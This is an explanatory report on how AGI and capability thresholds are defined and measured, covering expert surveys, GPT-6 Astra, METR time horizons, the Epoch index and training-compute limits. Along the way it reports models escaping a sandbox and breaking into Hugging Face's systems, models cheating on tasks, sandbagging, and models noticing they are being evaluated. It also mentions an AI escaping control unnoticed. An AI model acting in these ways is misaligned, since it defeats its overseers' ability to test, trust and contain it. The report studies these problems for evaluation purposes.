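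Economists expect AI to affect employment less than its abilities alone would suggest. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected in March 2026. Even in a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62.6% in 2025. That would be a large fall, but the participation rate would still be about 88% of its 2025 level.

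Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, has proposed a way to detect transformative AI earlier. If investors expect rapid growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise before the growth arrives, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). If investors expected AI to soon bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%.

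They are far lower. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of that to spending on AI infrastructure. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. This is decent evidence that investors do not expect an economic revolution soon. It is much weaker evidence about what the models can do, because investors may be wrong about the technology or may expect slow adoption. It is weaker still about civilisational harm, because this test would not detect an AI that took control before it raised growth.

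Definitions by ability can be applied before the effect occurs, because a developer can test a model before release, while there is still time to change the plan. However, the chosen ability may not be the dangerous one, especially when the definition requires competence at nearly everything. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A few months earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80% (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, 2026). By his estimate, a rule that applied only from AGI onwards would probably not have covered these models.

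Some writers combine the two approaches by naming an ability that they expect to be sufficient for the effect. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, gave the example of a "virtual professional", which AISafety.info describes as software that can do the majority of jobs people do remotely. Karnofsky's version is PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Evaluators can test for either before society has changed. The approach depends on a theory of how the ability leads to the effect, and such a theory could fail for economic growth, as the adoption example shows. Naming an ability is still the better choice for civilisational risk, because the analyst can pick one from a specific route to harm and does not need to predict how quickly firms will buy the product.

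### How wording changes forecasts

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey paper by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, mentions a poll on machine intelligence of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Donald Michie reported in 1973. Later surveys show more clearly how strongly the answers depend on the question.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Two questions were about when machines would outperform people at everything. The first, answered by 1,714 people, was about high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, answered by 774, was about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. For both, respondents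 were told to consider whether this was feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted it.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

This order is backwards, or at least very odd. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The gap also appeared in the first survey in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the answers of 352 researchers to that survey, put full automation 122 years away.

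| Survey | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | About 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or ignored the instruction to set adoption aside.

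The form of the question made a large difference even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone would have a certain probability of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away on average, and the second group put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two halves equal weight because nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the headline date of 2047 is a compromise between quite different answers.

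The dates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the same researchers thought AI was 22 years from an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. But wording is still a problem, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

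The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI much more tightly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median date was 2050.

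The change from 2047 to 2050 doesn't show that experts had become slightly more cautious, because the definition also changed. The newer definition excludes physical work and allows a system to cost more than a person, both of which should bring the date forward. It also requires a product on the market, which should push the date back. The question concerns what most of the panel will agree on, so each answer combines a forecast about technology with a forecast about colleagues' opinions. This can also mislead the people running the survey. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, the institute revised an earlier report after an error involving a similarly framed question.

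### One system, five definitions

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good test of these definitions because its abilities are so uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete multi-step business processes.

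| Definition | Kind | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Nature | Not shown, and probably not |
| AGI as ARC Prize defines it | Nature | Not shown, despite a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's own benchmark |
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | Nature | No |
| Transformative AI | Effect | Not so far |
| OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity | Dangerous ability | Yes |

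The office scores are the evidence most relevant to OpenAI's charter, but they are inconclusive because OpenAI's table gives no human scores for comparison, and people might do badly on AutomationBench too. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of valuable tasks from 44 occupations, would be a better guide, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a version of GDPval, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is hard to reconcile with a system that outperforms humans at most valuable work.

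ARC Prize's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when the test software preserved its internal reasoning between moves. With ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, its best score was 62.7%. At its highest setting, with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence of efficient learning, but only within closed games with fixed rules. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and the organisation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

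Astra fails the test for high-level machine intelligence because the test allows no exceptions and Astra cannot rewire a house. It would probably also fail the requirement that machines be cheaper than humans on some tasks that it does well. Its run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Astra would be cheaper only if the run had covered more than about 1,400 games, which is probably many times the real number.

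It is too early to say firmly whether Astra meets the definition of transformative AI. Neither growth nor interest rates showed anything like an industrial revolution when it appeared, but historians could still trace one back to it.

The cybersecurity threshold is the only one of the five that Astra clearly meets. It applies to a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. An analyst concerned about cyberattacks who defined advanced AI as AGI would have had no reason to take either precaution.

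### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch briefing, Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, adding, "I think it might be about this model". He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes his own opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

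Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, without defining it. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, using the term for an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, even a short-lived one. He had also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. Nobody has yet shown an AI building a billion-dollar company by itself, so Astra has not demonstrably met even this modest standard.

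Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered neither evidence nor definitions. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus accepted that Astra was a real advance in areas such as programming but thought it fell short of conventional definitions of AGI. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier listed ten things AI should be able to do, such as mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Marcus thinks Astra might meet one or two of them.

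Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several items on the list look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The objection is fair for the screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could write. But it does not make Huang's claim correct, because Astra also has yet to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which has not changed in eight years.

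Halperin, who also rejects the claim, described asking GPT-5.6 to transfer his old playlists between two music services. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The anecdote is weak evidence about Astra because it concerns the previous model, but it illustrates why the charter requires autonomy as well as skill. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more guarded than Brockman. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* quotes him as saying that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour".

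Nvidia and OpenAI both have a financial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells the chips that trained Astra and OpenAI sells Astra. Under OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft, its revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it reached AGI, which the contract reportedly tied to at least $100 billion in profit. OpenAI and Microsoft removed that link in April 2026, and the payments now run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. By September, OpenAI therefore no longer had that reason to declare AGI, although it still had a commercial interest in promoting Astra.

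Brockman had said in the spring that AGI would be "jagged", very strong at some tasks and weak at others, but with a high minimum for almost any intellectual task done on a computer. This definition is reasonable, and evaluators could test models against it. The results from September suggest that Astra's minimum was still too low. They also give little reason to single out Astra. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, OpenAI's own table puts Astra at 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. If that level of general ability made Astra AGI, the other two models were AGI already.

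## Testing whether a system has reached the level

Brockman's standard for AGI is a high minimum level of performance on almost any intellectual task done on a computer. To test whether a system meets it, somebody has to choose the tasks and set the minimum. Every level defined in words leaves such choices open, and they can change a result by more than a new generation of models does. For general capability, people have mostly made these choices by using METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or a scored definition of AGI.

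### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

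METR first chooses tasks that a program can score and that are each a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The suite that METR (2026) adopted in January has 228 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take humans from one second to more than 20 hours.

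Next, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. These people know less about the project than an employee would, so they probably take longer. Where METR has no reliable human time, as is usually the case for the longest tasks, it uses an expert's estimate. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

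The model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this software on a separate small set of tasks, and runs each test task about six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Every run ends as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half.

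Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a worked example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, which together imply a β of about 0.58. The curve then predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, which the curve does not show. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

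*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, up from about an hour in March 2025, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR needed new, harder tasks to measure horizons this long because its earlier suite was unreliable above 16 hours.

The 27 hours apply only to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse when METR tried tasks that depend on judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

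A horizon near the top of a suite can be very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range is so wide because the suite contained too few tasks that the model failed. When METR removed the tasks whose text is public, the estimate fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the removed tasks, which is evidence against the model having seen the answers in training. Almost all of the drop came from five optimisation tasks, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good.

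A more reliable model can also get a lower headline score, the 50% horizon. METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the 80% horizon almost doubled. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and removing them made the curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

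Changing the tasks can matter just as much. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A law with a three-hour threshold would have begun to cover GPT-5 then, five months after the model's release.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks and needs no human times. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind it, which uses the same S-shaped function σ:

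score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, by finding the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared only if other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. To fix the scale, the paper gives WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

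On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The table below applies the formula to WinoGrande and to an invented harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. It also includes an invented new model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 80%. Solving the formula for the new model's capability gives C = 2.5 + ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 4, or about 2.85.

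| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% (predicted) |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% (predicted) |
| Invented new model | 2.85 | 95% | 80% (given) |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by only ten points on WinoGrande but by 62 on the harder benchmark, although the difference in capability is the same. A raw benchmark score is therefore a poor threshold unless it lies in the steep part of that benchmark's curve.

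The absolute numbers have no meaning, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and the published index uses a rescaled version. A threshold on this scale therefore needs reference points. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models; o1-mini, for example, is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also convert capability into a time horizon, and the conversion fits METR's data fairly well (R² = 0.85). It gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, whereas METR had measured 2 hours 17 minutes at the time.

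A single number also hides what a model is good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken. Someone worried about cyberattacks would need the coding result but not the photograph one. The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

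### Scored definitions of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for judging whether a system counts as AGI, which a time horizon or an ECI score can't establish. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman without being AGI. In 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI".

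Morris and colleagues' levels gave people better terms for describing AGI, but they did not supply a set of tasks for testing whether a system has reached a level. Two evaluators could agree that expert AGI means performing at the 90th percentile on most cognitive tasks and still disagree about every model because they had different tasks in mind.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics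 and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

The total is easy to misread because a weakness in one domain may matter far more than its 10% weight suggests. A system with zero for memory storage and full marks everywhere else would score 90%, but it would forget each day's work and might be useless as an employee. It could still be extremely dangerous in a single afternoon. None of the ten domains is hacking or biology, so the score is a reasonable measure of how human-like a system's mind is but a weak guide to whether the system could help to kill people.

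### Scores that stop being informative

Even a well-chosen benchmark may not stay useful for long. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Under the ECI formula, a model with a capability of 4.0 would score 99.8% on the invented harder benchmark above, and one with 4.5 would score 99.97%. Both would usually get everything right on a test of 100 questions, so the test would usually not distinguish them. Yet the gap in capability between them is almost half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

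Astra has already caused this problem for another measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, tries to estimate how long a task the model can complete without writing out its reasoning. The central estimate is 7.2 hours, but the 95% interval runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks.

A saturated test suite still works for some thresholds. If a rule applies at eight hours, evaluators can use a suite that stops working at 16 hours to check whether a model has passed eight. Saturation is a problem when the threshold is close to the top of the test, or when evaluators want to know how far past the threshold a model has gone.

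### High averages and weak points

Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to test basic rather than advanced abilities. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions about text and images, covering 20 capabilities. In one example, the system is shown a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

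In the accompanying paper *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got it right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

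Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If its errors are independent and it cannot correct them, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

Whether such weak points reduce the danger depends on the route to harm. Criminals looking for a software flaw can discard 99 bad answers and use the hundredth, so the model's best work matters most to them. An AI trying to escape its developer's control unnoticed may be caught after one mistake, so its worst work matters too. An average score gives little information about a model's best or worst work.

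### From tests to real work

A model can do very well on tests and much less well on work that people pay for. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

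Progress on the index has been very fast, but it is hard to assign Astra a single level when it solves almost every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier and fails about four out of five freelance projects.

Companies' own records also suggest shorter horizons than benchmarks do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A horizon of 27 hours would suggest much higher figures. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

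Part of that gap may come from the company data. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve. They also don't time people on the same tasks under test conditions, as METR does for part of its suite. But there is good reason to think much of the gap is real. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself had acknowledged between its tasks and real work: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes are seldom costly. METR also rated the messiness of its original tasks out of 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the longer ones averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

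The size of the gap should vary with the kind of harm. Breaking into a computer is much like a benchmark task, since the attack either works or fails and the attacker finds out at once. METR's horizons may therefore be a fair guide to hacking, but they are probably a poor guide to whether an AI could run a political campaign or keep a group of human helpers loyal for a year.

### Tools, budgets and suspicious models

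A developer can raise a finished model's score without further training. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 when the test software preserved its reasoning is an extreme case. METR saw smaller shifts when it changed its test software in January 2026. On the same tasks, o3's measured time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in average scores.

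More computation at the time of use can have a similar effect. Suppose a model finds a working attack on 20% of attempts and its user can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will produce at least one success 89% of the time, but a test that allows only one attempt would show a 20% success rate. Repetition helps less when the model fails the same tasks every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

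Models can also notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether an AI behaves as its developer intends. Its good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

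A model that detects it is being tested on maths still has to solve the problems, so detection alone does not distort a test of capability. The result becomes misleading if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR looked for this when it tested GPT-5 before release. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped to establish that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning depends on that reasoning being honest and readable, and will be less useful if it stops being either.

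### What a pass and a failure show

A system that passes a sound test has the ability being tested, but a system that fails may have it too if the evaluators gave it poor tools, too little time or a badly worded prompt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* adds that a model can also score low because it refuses to answer or is sandbagging.

A model can also fail every trial of a task by chance, even if it sometimes succeeds at that task. If it fails all six attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. If it fails all twenty, the rate could still be as high as 14%, which would be more than enough for an attacker who can make a hundred attempts.

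A pass also needs checking, because the model may have cheated or seen the answers during training. METR's review of GPT-5, for example, found many cases of cheating. Evaluators can usually tell whether a pass is genuine by reading the transcript or setting a fresh version of the task. A failure is harder to confirm, because nobody can try all the prompts, tools and budgets that might have turned it into a success.

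Developers who want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore need a longer argument. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the easiest way is to compare the new model with an older one that they already consider safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, it probably poses no greater biological risk. This works for small models, but it cannot show that a model is safe if it scores higher than all earlier ones.

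Developers can test whether a stronger model removes a particular bottleneck. If experts think that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, and the model cannot teach those skills, the obstacle remains. This conclusion depends on the experts having identified the right bottleneck. A more direct method is to simulate most of the attack, give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, and compare how many succeed. This is slower and more expensive, and the laboratory trial of novices described earlier shows that the results can be inconclusive when few people succeed in either group.

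Most of these tests need a finished model, so they come too late for a rule about training. Testing partly trained models helps somewhat, but the Forum notes that developers may learn little from benchmark results before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable one. As an early sign, developers can track how well the model predicts scientific text, though this measure has the same weaknesses as pretraining loss. Even after training, METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's horizon.

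### Writing the threshold down

Someone who sets a capability threshold has to state which tasks count, how often the model must succeed, what resources it may use on each attempt, which tools it has, whether its safeguards are on, and how much room to leave for error. Leaving any of these out lets the developer or evaluator decide it later, when they may already know which answer they want.

The required success rate alone can decide whether a system has reached the level. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, so it meets a two-hour threshold only at the lower rate. Extending the same curve to other success rates gives the following values.

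| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The first and last rows are calculations rather than measurements. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more short tasks and depend heavily on details of the method. A modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made the 80% values somewhat too short. Even so, the success rate matters a great deal, and the right one depends on the harm: 20% may be too strict for an attacker who can easily try many times, and 80% may be too lenient for an AI that has to avoid detection at every step.

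Evaluators should normally turn safeguards off when testing what a model can do, because refusals would otherwise look like inability. Testing with safeguards on measures how much of that ability an ordinary user can reach. A company that keeps its model on its own servers needs both results. For a model that anyone can download, the test without safeguards matters more, since users can remove them.

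The margin for error can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is above it on METR's central estimate of 12 hours, but below it on private tasks alone, at just over seven hours. A cautious regulator could act when the upper end of METR's uncertainty interval passes eight hours. That rule would also have applied to the previous model, Opus 4.5, which METR put at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper end of 12 hours 9 minutes.

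A usable threshold for cyberattacks might read: "With safeguards off, internet access and up to $10,000 of computation per attempt, the model attempts a set of unpublished break-ins that take experts about eight hours each, and the upper end of the 95% interval for its success rate is at least 50%." If the model completes seven of 20 tasks, its success rate is 35% and the interval runs from about 18% to 57%, so it meets the threshold. If it completes 35 of 100, the rate is the same but the interval is about 26% to 45%, so it does not. Unlike a rule based only on the central estimate, this one gives a developer that believes its model is below the threshold a reason to pay for more tests.

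## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A test like the one for break-ins requires a finished model, unpublished tasks and a lot of money. Counting training compute requires none of these. A developer can estimate the compute before training, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. In an October 2025 article with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI added that compute can be compared across organisations.

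Those conveniences would be worth little if compute had nothing to do with capability. The link comes from scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve as developers train them with more resources. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss, a model's error in predicting text, falls smoothly as training compute rises, so long as the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text:

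loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, and models with lower loss turned out to be better at a wide range of tasks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* treats these laws as the basis for using compute to identify potentially dangerous models. Kaplan and McCandlish later helped found Anthropic, and in December 2026 they disclosed how loose the link between compute and capability had become.

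### How to count FLOP

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When a model processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

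A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13) therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just below California's 10^26. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take the model over California's threshold too.

The formula works well for models whose developers publish the details. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reported.

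Estimating training compute takes more care for mixture-of-experts models, because they send each token through only some of their parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Training those 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion in the calculation would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

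An auditor who does not know the size of the model can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second. If 25,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, they do 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore exempts universities and most start-ups without a separate test of company size.

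Outsiders often have to guess most of these numbers. In the discussion under backslashN's post on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised an estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models after the company's disclosure. The old guess was 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which the formula turns into 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The new guess of 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives 7.3 × 10^25. Both sets of guesses were plausible, but only the old one puts the model above California's threshold, by a factor of three.

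Nesov also had to guess how precise the arithmetic was. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce about twice the FLOP count. If a rule counts every operation equally, switching to 8-bit arithmetic could double a developer's total without a comparable gain in capability.

### Where 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 came from

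The 10^26 FLOP threshold entered policy in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on models above it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the strongest model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The order did not cover models already on the market and seems to have been aimed at the next generation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had crossed the threshold as of February 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order, but California and New York later adopted the same threshold.

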